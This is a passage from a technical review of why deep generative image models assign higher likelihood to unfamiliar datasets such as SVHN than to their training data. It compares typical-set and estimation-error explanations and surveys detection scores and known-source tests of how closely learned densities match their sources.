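If a model fits its source well, the second dataset must therefore have lower entropy than the source, or only slightly higher. This holds even when the model's density at the second dataset is entirely wrong, so we should expect simple datasets to outscore complex ones under both explanations.

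Kim and Yoon turned this inequality into a lower bound that rises with the amount of Gaussian noise added to the second dataset. They tested it by adding noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Noise raises the entropy of SVHN, as the entropy explanation requires. But if a model had wrongly placed a narrow peak of density around smooth images, noise would also raise the AUROC by moving the images off that peak. The result therefore confirms that smoothness matters but doesn't show whether the source density also favours smooth images.

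Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that the two sources can produce the same inputs. Without this overlap, a perfect model would give the second dataset an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Because trained models do not assign such values, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may partly cause the reversal.

### Pixel variance in flows

The Gaussian example is closely related to the second-order argument of Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), which predicts that the dataset with the smaller pixel variance scores higher. For a standard Gaussian, the curvature ∇²log p is −1 in every direction, and the narrow dataset's variance is smaller by 0.75. Their formula therefore gives the narrow dataset an advantage of ½ × 3,072 × 0.75 = 1,152 nats. The formula is exact here because the log-density is quadratic.

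The prediction for a constant-volume Glow would have the same sign if the flow mapped images to a Laplace or logistic distribution instead of a Gaussian. The datasets' variances also predict the order of the results for the ImageNet model, since ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest.

The derivation treats the means of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as equal. They differ by less than 38 grey levels at every position, but a difference near 38 is not negligible when a typical SVHN pixel has a standard deviation of about 56 levels. A more serious problem is that the prediction for a constant-volume Glow uses only the variances of individual pixels. Scrambling the pixel positions of every SVHN image in the same way would leave the predicted gap unchanged, although any good image model relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. The formula may have the right sign for these datasets, but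 it leaves out most of what a flow learns.

### The case for estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the models cause the failures. They first prove that no detector works against every alternative, because a detector reduces each input to a score, and different distributions can have the same distribution of scores. For example, suppose each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is rotated about the origin until its two coordinates are equal. The new points all lie on a line, but their log-densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so neither the likelihood nor its distance from the average can separate the two sets. Whether a detector has failed therefore depends on which alternatives it is meant to detect.

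For the alternatives in the image experiments, they find it reasonable to assume disjoint support, meaning that no image could come from both sources. For example, they would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 source even with infinite samples. If this assumption holds, the CIFAR-10 source has zero density at a house number, and any model of that source that gives house numbers a high density is wrong.

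They support this by pointing out that no method can perfectly separate sources whose supports overlap. However, the unavoidable error may be tiny. The wide and narrow Gaussians overlap everywhere, yet a rule that splits them at radius 40 makes a mistake less than once in e²⁶⁵ samples.

When the distributions overlap, a bad model can also detect outsiders better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating one trained Glow as the source and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model scored worse than the source on held-out samples (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was slightly better at telling them from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). This is a good reason not to judge a density model by how well it detects outsiders, but it doesn't establish whether the CIFAR-10 source can produce house numbers.

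Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 flips consists of sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the all-heads sequence. Replacing one particular 75-head sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, because all heads is about 850 billion times as probable as the sequence it replaces. So the goal of fitting high total probability into a small set can't be the reason for excluding all heads. The typical set is special only in that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and it is unclear why that should matter for a detector.

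*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) uses a fair coin to illustrate a related problem. All sequences of flips of a given length are equally probable, so every sequence is typical, including one that is all heads. Most people would still suspect the coin after 100 heads in a row, because they can think of another process that would produce them. On this view, the useful quantity is the probability of the source given the input, which depends on the alternative sources as well as on the input's density under that source.

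### How little error is enough

If the density the models assign to house numbers is an error, it must be one that neither makes them generate house numbers nor lowers held-out likelihood much. Zhang and colleagues show that such an error can easily occur, using an example similar to the earlier one with 100 coin flips. The true distribution is uniform over a million items, and the model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability onto 100 items outside that set. Each of those 100 is then slightly more probable under the model than any real item, but the average negative log-likelihood of real data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156.

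High dimensions allow much smaller errors. Suppose the source s is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the model is

p(x) = (1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰) s(x) + e⁻¹⁰⁰ n(x),

where n is a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.5 centred 1,000 units from the origin.

- The average log-likelihood of real data falls by about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ nats, which no held-out test could detect.
- The model would need to produce about 10⁴³ samples before one came from n.
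- Samples of n have an average log-likelihood of −H(n) − 100 under the model. As n has 2,129 nats less entropy than s, they score 2,029 nats above real data.

The source would assign those inputs log-likelihoods about half a million nats below those of real data. The model assigns much higher likelihoods to samples from both the narrow Gaussian at the origin and this distant one than to real data, but only the distant one ranks higher because of an error. A histogram of the model's likelihoods would not distinguish the two cases.

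The same arithmetic applies to the Glow trained on SVHN, which encodes house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension. If it were mixed into a model of CIFAR-10 with weight e⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture would need at most 100 nats more per image than the SVHN Glow alone, or 0.047 bits per dimension. The mixture would therefore encode house numbers at no more than 2.104 bits per dimension, far below the 3.464 for held-out CIFAR-10 images.

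Such mixtures prove that a tiny error is enough, but they don't explain why training would put the error where SVHN is. One possible reason is the architecture. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work by other groups showing that convolutional flows rely too heavily on local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. A dataset with the same local patterns then gets a high density whether or not its images resemble the training images as a whole.

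Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, provide evidence for such an effect. They trained models on a single, visually complex CIFAR-10 image and ranked the whole test set by estimated density. The rank correlation with the same type of model trained on all of CIFAR-10 was 0.89 and 0.84 at two checkpoints for Glow, and 0.96 and 0.94 for iGPT, an autoregressive model. A single complex image contains almost no information about how common simple images are, so the network or its training must supply much of the ranking. Still, a bias toward simple images could happen to be correct for CIFAR-10, so the ranking within the test set may be roughly right even if the model did not learn it from the data.

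Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty that lowered the probability of out-of-distribution images, and found that its likelihood on in-distribution data could stay high. Models with and without the reversal can therefore fit the data about equally well, but ordinary training produces models with the reversal.

### High density on thin sets

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how a region can have high density but negligible probability. They use a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other component has a small weight δ and is a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread has a higher peak density than the sheet when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread has about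 ten times the sheet's peak density but only a thousandth of the total probability.

The *local intrinsic dimension* at a point is the number of directions in which the data can vary around it. For the same probability, each direction in which the data cannot vary raises the density by another factor of σ/ε. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them an enormous density while their total probability stays close to zero. It cannot do the same for a more complex dataset, because a high density over a larger volume would add up to a substantial probability, and the model would then generate such images.

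To check this, they estimated the local intrinsic dimension from trained models and classified an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its dimension were high. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936. For one trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it rose from 0.073 to 0.951. SVHN and MNIST images do seem to lie in thin regions of the learned density. But the estimates describe the model, so they don't show whether the source density has the same thin regions.

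Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably share no images, but they reject poor fit as the explanation because models also give their own samples lower likelihoods than outside data. For example, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples much lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. A model cannot be a poor fit to itself, so this shows that a region can have high density but low probability under these models.

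But the e⁻¹⁰⁰ mixture would behave the same way. Nearly all its samples come from the good component, and they score below samples from the distant component. Kamkari and colleagues themselves say that a good model can depart from the source density around a set of small volume, which is very close to what Zhang and colleagues mean by estimation error. Much of the disagreement is over whether to call a model a poor fit when it is wrong only in regions where it almost never generates samples.

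### Densities depend on the coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) question whether a ranking by density means anything. They start from the change-of-variables formula that flows use. Re-expressing the data with an invertible function lowers the density wherever the function stretches space and raises it wherever the function squeezes space, but the data still contain the same information.

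Storing the square root of each brightness value x between 0 and 1, instead of x itself, multiplies the density at that value by 2√x, which is 1.8 at x = 0.81 and 0.2 at x = 0.01. An image with every value at 0.81 therefore gains a factor of 9 per value, or 3.17 bits per dimension, over an image with every value at 0.01. This gain comes entirely from how the file records brightness, and it is about three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original Glow experiment.

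Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version. If the density is positive everywhere on a convex space, then for any continuous positive score with a lower bound above zero, some change of coordinates makes the density equal that score at every point. Only one coordinate has to change. If the chosen score is constant, every input has the same density and is typical, so comparing likelihoods with the entropy doesn't avoid the problem. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution unchanged.

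In the Gaussian example, writing the density in terms of radius and angles adds a factor of r³⁰⁷¹, which moves the peak to near radius 55.4, where the samples are. The apparent conflict between high density and typical samples came partly from using Cartesian coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues object that an input with zero density in one coordinate system has zero density in all of them, so a perfect model could still reject inputs outside the source's support. The proof also doesn't apply directly to discrete models such as PixelCNN, which show the reversal too. And while it shows that a ranking by density depends on the choice of coordinates, it doesn't explain why models trained on ordinary pixel values keep producing this particular ranking.

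The ratio of two densities over the same inputs does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. This objection therefore does not apply to an experiment that uses such a ratio, although any error in either density still carries over to the ratio.

### Whether the sources overlap

Much of the dispute concerns the source's density at inputs that nobody has seen it produce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of disjoint support is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density under both sources.

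Noise alone can give house numbers positive density under the CIFAR-10 source, but the overlap is far too small to support the typical-set explanation. Suppose a house number differs from the nearest noise-free CIFAR-10 image by 30 grey levels in a typical colour value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. Its log-density under the noise is then lower than that of the noise-free image by ½ × 3,072 × 30², or about 1.4 million nats. If the earlier entropy estimate is right, a perfect model would show the reversal only if the divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 source were below about 4,300 bits, or 3,000 nats.

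People collected CIFAR-10 from real photographs of trucks, ships and other things, and such a procedure might occasionally let through a close-up of a house number. If a fraction w of the CIFAR-10 source's images were draws from the SVHN source, the SVHN source's divergence from the CIFAR-10 source would be at most log₂(1/w) bits. With one such image in a billion, the limit would be about 30 bits, and a perfect model would rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. Even a fraction of 2⁻⁴³⁰⁰, roughly one in 10¹²⁹⁴, would be enough to produce that ranking.

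The calculation therefore shows that a real overlap in the source, like a serious error in a model, requires only a tiny amount of probability. To rule out that overlap, the intuition that CIFAR-10 would never contain a house number, even with infinite samples, has to hold to more than a thousand decimal places. I would not put much weight on anyone's intuition at that scale, and no dataset could check it.

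### Consequences for stand-ins

If the typical-set explanation is right, a model can show the reversal and still be an accurate stand-in. The source distribution would also have high density at an image of a house number, so an experimenter could keep using the model despite the strange ranking.

If estimation error is the cause, the learned density is wrong away from the data, possibly by thousands of nats, even when held-out likelihood and samples look excellent. Averages over real images could still be accurate, because real images rarely fall in the regions where the density is wrong. An experiment that edits images and compares their densities, or searches for the most probable image, would measure the error directly.

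## Experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers have tested the explanations indirectly, by changing the score they compute, the model, or the images they give it. Most of these researchers were trying to build a better detector of unfamiliar images, which can show that raw likelihood is a poor score without showing why.

### The typicality test

The test of typical-set membership that Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) proposed works on batches of M images:

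1. Average the negative log-likelihood of the training images. This serves as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from 5,000 held-out images. For each batch, record the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its own distance exceeds the threshold.

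The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

| Model | Images in the batch | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Held-out CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow trained on ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
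| PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Averaging over M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M but doesn't change the gap between two datasets' averages, so larger batches make any such gap easier to detect. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, flagging 44% of two-image SVHN batches under the CIFAR-10 model. Both explanations predict a difference in averages, so the test would flag SVHN batches even if the model's density at those images were wrong by thousands of bits.

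The failures are more informative. The PixelCNN gave letters nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, so no batch size would help much. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average negative log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the entropy estimate than that of held-out faces, so by this definition the CIFAR-10 images are more typical of the face model than real faces are. This is consistent with the typical-set explanation, because a dataset can lie inside the typical set and still fill so little of it that the model would never generate such images. But if so, an image's membership in the typical set doesn't indicate where it came from.

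For single images, the test becomes a two-sided threshold on likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues tried this with their flow-matching models. For the CIFAR-10 model, it raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it against CelebA from 0.496 to 0.421. When they pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the least typical scores belonged to CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the pool, so a two-sided threshold flags real CIFAR-10 images at both ends.

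Entropy is an average over a model's own samples, but in the first step Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it from training images because samples gave worse results. With samples, the share of two-image SVHN batches that the ImageNet model flagged fell from 78% to 29%. The FashionMNIST Glow flagged no batches of letters even at M = 25, down from 100% with training images. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that better models would close the gap. Under a perfect model the two estimates would agree apart from sampling noise, so these flows did contain estimation error, though the comparison doesn't show that the error lies at the foreign images.

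### Structure left over after prediction

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used an autoregressive model's predictions instead of its density. They subtracted the model's prediction from each colour value and divided by the typical size of the error to get a sequence of residuals. If the predictions are right, the residuals of images from the source are *white noise*, meaning they are uncorrelated with one another. The residuals of an unfamiliar image should retain some of its structure, such as the outline of a face.

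To measure the leftover structure, they used the Box–Pierce statistic from time-series analysis,

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²,

where d is the number of values and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between residuals l places apart. They included only multiples of 96 places, since 96 values (32 pixels of three colours) separate a pixel from the one directly above it. A large Q suggests an outlier.

The table compares the AUROC of this score with those of three others. The compressor ratio divides the model's likelihood by the probability that a general-purpose image compressor implies. The last three rows use a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels instead of a neural network.

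| Model and score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CelebA against SVHN | CelebA against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| PixelCNN++, two-sided likelihood | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| PixelCNN++, compressor ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++, white noise | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian, likelihood | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
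| Gaussian, two-sided likelihood | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian, white noise | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a failed likelihood test is not clear evidence of a bad model, partly because the same PixelCNN++ that ranks house numbers too high can detect them with a white noise test. That test needs only the average of each predicted distribution, which they count as an advantage because it makes the test less sensitive to estimation error. However, a network could get every average right and still assign the wrong probabilities around it, so the test can succeed when the density is wrong.

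Their second reason is that even the Gaussian shows the reversal, and more strongly than PixelCNN++, so deep networks aren't the only models that produce it. A Gaussian learns only the mean and the covariances, and these are enough to rank smooth house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. That fits the entropy explanation. But a Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, so its reversal could still be due to estimation error.

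Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the source density up to a bound. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the source, then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of its samples. To make outliers, they set half of the autoencoder's hidden code to zero, which should produce images of unusually high density. Both models correctly ranked the outliers above ordinary samples, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the source did. Energy-based models had looked promising because they sometimes give foreign images lower likelihoods than familiar ones. This result suggests that those lower likelihoods may be errors.

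In this artificial case, then, the reversal was a true property of the source. But the design assumes the point in dispute, that the source gives the outliers positive density. This was certain here because the same decoder made the outliers and the ordinary samples, but the CIFAR-10 source may not give positive density to images of house numbers.

Bomatter and colleagues applied a related test to continuous flows. They ran each image backwards through the flow to get 3,072 noise values, which under a perfect model would look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They checked whether the values were Gaussian and whether their power spectrum was flat. For the CIFAR-10 model, a score combining the two checks had an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA.

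In the same test, some CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds left visible patches in the noise, an error that Bomatter and colleagues attribute to the network's architecture. If such images are more common in CIFAR-10 than the Gaussian implies, the model gives the region containing them too little total probability, so its density at those images is too low on average. The estimation-error explanation requires the opposite error at house numbers, which are also simple images. That explanation could still be right, because a model can assign too little density to simple images from its own source and too much to simple images from elsewhere. But the result suggests that high density at simple CIFAR-10 images is not just an artefact of the network.

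### What the networks learn

Several groups asked instead which features of an image determine its likelihood. Ren and colleagues argued in 2019 that the background dominates. For example, the number of black pixels in an MNIST or FashionMNIST image predicts its likelihood well. They trained a second model on a noisy version of the data so that it would capture the background but not the objects, then scored each image by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. The ratio separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.931.

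Serrà and colleagues reported in 2020 that likelihood closely follows how well a general-purpose compressor such as PNG can shrink an image, and they proposed the compressor ratio as a correction. Later tests of the correction gave conflicting results. For models trained on CelebA, Wang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.99 against CIFAR-10 and 1.00 against SVHN, whereas Bomatter and colleagues found 0.224 and 0.077. The two tests used different models and may also have used different compressors or face crops. Bomatter and colleagues also found that the correction lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.729 for a model trained on SVHN, where raw likelihood already worked.

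The link between likelihood and compressibility fits both explanations. An accurate model should give simple images from its source high likelihoods, because they take few bits to encode. A network that had only learned to compress images of any kind would show the same link.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate copies of Glow on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which the CIFAR datasets came. Every pair of copies ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. Changing the training data from animals and vehicles to house numbers therefore had little effect on which images Glow ranked highest.

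They traced this ordering to local detail. Likelihoods from a small Glow that saw only 8 × 8 patches correlated above 0.95 with those from the full network. An even simpler score, based on a histogram of how much each pixel differs from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, correlated above 0.83. They also made hybrid images by combining the strength of each spatial frequency in one image with its position (the phase) in another. People recognise the object from the image that supplied the phases, but the hybrid's likelihood correlated below 0.05 with that image's likelihood and above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths.

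These results favour the view that architecture determines much of the density a model assigns away from its training data. The typical-set explanation can also account for them if the true sources share the same local statistics and those statistics contribute most of the entropy. This is plausible for photographs, where most of the bits describe fine detail.

Schirrmeister and colleagues built a detector that scores an image by log p_in(x) − log p_g(x), where p_in is a model of the familiar dataset and p_g is a model of Tiny Images. With Glow for both models, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.939. It fell to 0.166 when they replaced only the Tiny Images Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same data. If both models of Tiny Images were accurate, swapping them would leave every ratio unchanged, so at least one must contain errors large enough to reverse the ranking.

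Schirrmeister and colleagues report that PixelCNN++ improves on Glow much more for CIFAR images than for house numbers. This suggests that Glow exaggerates the reversal by giving complex images too little density. But PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 still has an AUROC of only 0.126 against SVHN, so most of the reversal remains after removing that much error.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the layers of RealNVP, a flow similar to Glow. Each *coupling layer* splits the image into a part x_id that it leaves alone and a part x_change that it transforms:

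y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) ⊙ exp(s(x_id)).

The networks s and t take only x_id as input. The volume term in the likelihood is the sum of the outputs of s, so training favours large values of s. But large values also push y_change away from the centre of the Gaussian unless −t(x_id) is close to x_change. A layer therefore contributes a high likelihood when it can predict the pixels in x_change from those in x_id.

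In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, and guessing that a pixel resembles its neighbours works on almost any image. A RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. When the top or bottom half of the image was hidden instead, the first layer predicted that half poorly, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits, because an earlier layer had stored information about it in the other half.

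Kirichenko and colleagues then altered the architecture to obstruct these shortcuts. One change made information pass through three layers before the flow could use it to update the same part of the image. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Another change forced the information inside s and t through a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 values. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but left that of clothing about the same.

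The bottleneck experiment is the clearest evidence that held-out likelihood does not determine how a flow ranks clothing and digits. If two flows fit clothing equally well but assign digits very different likelihoods, at least one is badly wrong about digits, though the experiment doesn't identify which. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the bottleneck because it brought the ranking closer to what people expect, and a typical-set advocate could answer that the original flow modeled the source density correctly. Their comparison of clothing likelihoods also relies on histograms, in which a difference of many bits per image would be hard to see.

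### The spread of log-probabilities in real images

The Gaussian picture of a typical set predicts that nearly all images from a source have almost the same log-density. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli tested this in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025), using 50,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. They trained a network to output the log-density directly, using two objectives. One matches the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image, as in an ordinary diffusion model. The other matches the derivative of the log-density with respect to the noise level, which makes densities in separate regions of image space comparable.

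The most and least probable photographs differed in density by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 32,000 nats. The log densities of 50,000 samples from a Gaussian in the same 4,096 dimensions would span only about 400 nats. The highest-density photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the lowest-density ones were full of fine texture.

A tolerance of a few hundred nats around the entropy would exclude many of these photographs, and a tolerance wide enough to include them would also admit many images from other distributions. This helps explain why the typicality test does poorly on single images. The test can still work on large batches, because the average log-density is stable even when individual log-densities vary widely.

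Yet the same result supports the other half of the typical-set explanation, the claim that a region can have high density but low probability. A random draw of 50,000 photographs included some from both extremes of density. The low-density regions must therefore have close to 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the high-density ones, since otherwise almost all the photographs drawn would have been simple. This suggests that a source can have very high density at simple images and still produce mostly complex ones.

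All these densities come from a learned model, so Guth and colleagues checked whether they depend on the particular training images. They split the training set into two halves and trained one network on images from each. With 10 training images each, the networks produced very different log-densities. With 100,000 each, they gave nearly the same log-density to every image in both training sets. The estimates for the highest-density images needed the most training data to converge.

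Guth and colleagues point out that the two networks could share a bias. Glow networks trained on different datasets produce nearly identical rankings, which shows how strong a shared bias can be. The check also used only ImageNet photographs, so it does not test the density assigned to images from other sources.

### Why a good detector can have a bad density

An AUROC depends only on how a score ranks images. Doubling every log-likelihood a model produces would double the entropy estimate but leave each AUROC unchanged. A score can therefore separate two datasets perfectly even when every log-density is wrong by thousands of nats.

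Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutional parts of Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the model's fit to FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Over 784 pixels, that adds about 1,500 bits per image to the model's divergence from the source. An experimenter who chose a stand-in by how well it detects digits would therefore pick the model that describes clothing much less accurately.

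Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found something similar by stopping Glow's training early. Their score measures how strongly an image would change the network in a single training step:

S(x) = log ‖∇_θ log p(x)‖²,

where θ contains the parameters of one layer. Unfamiliar images should call for larger changes. Partially trained models mostly detected them as well as fully trained ones or better. On complex training data, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images kept widening after it was already large enough for detection. On simple data such as SVHN, further training closed the gap and the scores began to overlap. Longer training can therefore improve the density while making the detector worse. The result does not favour either explanation of the reversal, because a gradient can be large at an image whether its density is right or wrong.

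In the most extreme case, Kim and Yoon turned their experiment with added noise into a detector. A practical detector has no labels identifying the foreign images, so it cannot add noise only to them. Kim and Yoon therefore used a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, to compare each input with stored features of the training images. The input receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where λ is its highest cosine similarity to any stored image and α sets the overall strength. Less familiar images get more noise, and the final score is the flow's likelihood of the noisy image. Across ten pairs of datasets, the training data received higher likelihoods than the foreign data.

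Kim and Yoon then gave the flow only noise at the chosen strength, without the images, and detection worked about as well. In this version, the separate network supplies all the information about the image, and the flow only measures how strong the noise is. Kim and Yoon take this as evidence that the ranking of likelihoods depends more on entropy than on image content. The result is also easy to reconcile with estimation error, since almost any density that falls as noise increases would produce the same ranking, even one that is badly wrong at every real image.

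## Tests of how closely a learned model matches its source

A model can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still have a badly wrong density, so an experimenter needs other ways to test a stand-in. The most direct test compares the learned probability of an input with its true probability. This requires a source with known probabilities, such as the trained Glow that Zhang and colleagues used in place of real images. (Benchmarks with known mutual information apply the same idea to a single quantity.)

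### Language models with a known source

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, ran such a test on text. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and declared the result to be the true language. Its samples read roughly like English, and it gives an exact probability for any sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained new models on one million of its samples: a small and a medium GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older kind of network. For each of 500,000 fresh samples x, they computed

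error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_L is the true probability and p_M is the new model's.

The new models underestimated the probability of most sequences, and the error grew as the sequences became rarer. By about the fifth pass through the data, the medium GPT-2's error had almost vanished on its training sequences, both common and rare, but it remained on new sequences.

Part of this result is unavoidable. Averaged over samples from the source, the error equals minus the KL divergence from source to model, so it is negative for every imperfect model. Suppose a model gives half of a language 1.5 times its true probability and the other half 0.5 times. The total is still right, but the average error is −0.14 nats. How the error changes with rarity and with more data is more informative. LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million samples, using 500,000 new ones in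 each of 60 rounds. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The medium GPT-2's perplexity on held-out sequences fell from 25.4 to 21.6. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

To find out which sequences had received the missing probability, the researchers edited the 500,000 test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens, up to 30 times each. This produced 15 million sequences, most of them presumably ungrammatical. The model's probabilities were about right for sequences with a few edits and too high for those with more. The model also assigned too much probability to random strings of tokens.

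This kind of estimation error away from the data could only be inferred from the image experiments, but here it is measured directly. The error does not reverse the ranking of real and garbled sentences. The model can give a garbled sentence a thousand times its true probability and still rate it far less probable than a real one. Scoring garbled sequences one at a time also doesn't show how much probability they hold in total.

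LeBrun and colleagues point out that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one. Errors on real text could be larger for two reasons. The GPT-2 models had the same architecture as the source, which should have made the source easier to learn. LeBrun and colleagues also found that the errors were worse for artificial languages with lower entropy.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) uses a known source with 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. If training fully converges, a model's average prediction for each token should equal that token's frequency. But models trained with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, or with either of two related optimizers gave rare tokens too little probability. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced the lowest KL divergence from the source. LeBrun and colleagues trained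 their GPT-2 models with Adam, so the optimizer may explain part of their result. However, a rare sequence need not contain rare tokens, and the 2026 paper does not isolate how much of the difference in divergence comes from rare tokens.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) takes its source from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states and emits a symbol at each step. The divergence of the source p_A from the model p_θ then splits into one part for each state q:

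KL(p_A‖p_θ) = Σ_q Σ_{σ→q} p(σ) KL(p_A(·|q)‖p_θ(·|σ)).

The inner sum covers every opening σ that leads to state q, and p(σ) is the probability that a string starts with σ. An experimenter can use this to see which states the model learned badly. The weights are the source's probabilities, so errors after an opening that the source never produces have zero weight.

*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) counts how often each token follows each other token in generated sequences, then computes the divergence of those frequencies from the true transition probabilities. This divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one that maximum likelihood minimises, so it heavily penalises a sampler for transitions that the source rarely makes. Because the test compares only neighbouring tokens, it can miss errors in how a sampler relates distant tokens.

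### Designed image datasets

Image models such as generative adversarial networks have no tractable density to compare with a known one. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) therefore controlled a few visible features of the training images and counted how often those features appeared in the models' samples. The adversarial networks and variational autoencoders they tested behaved similarly.

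A model trained on images that all contained six dots generated images with anywhere from four to nine, so it did not reproduce even a feature that never varied. When the training images were discs coloured either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, which never occurred in the training data. When the training discs were 30% or 90% red, the generated discs stayed in two separate groups.

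Zhao and colleagues also tested combinations of features. In one dataset, each image had three handwritten digits, and the training images used only 10 to 160 of the 1,000 possible combinations. Models trained on 10 or 20 combinations generated almost exactly those combinations. As the number rose towards 100 and beyond, the models still generated nearly all of the training combinations but also many new ones. On a similar dataset of coloured discs, changing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, nor did halving or doubling the amount of data.

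In this case, the training data show that the new combinations are mismatches with the source, though they may look like welcome creativity. Zhao and colleagues counted a combination as generated only if it appeared at least a tenth as often as each training combination would if all were equally common. With 100 training combinations, that is at least one sample in a thousand. If the source produced a combination that often, the chance of its being absent from 100,000 training images would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

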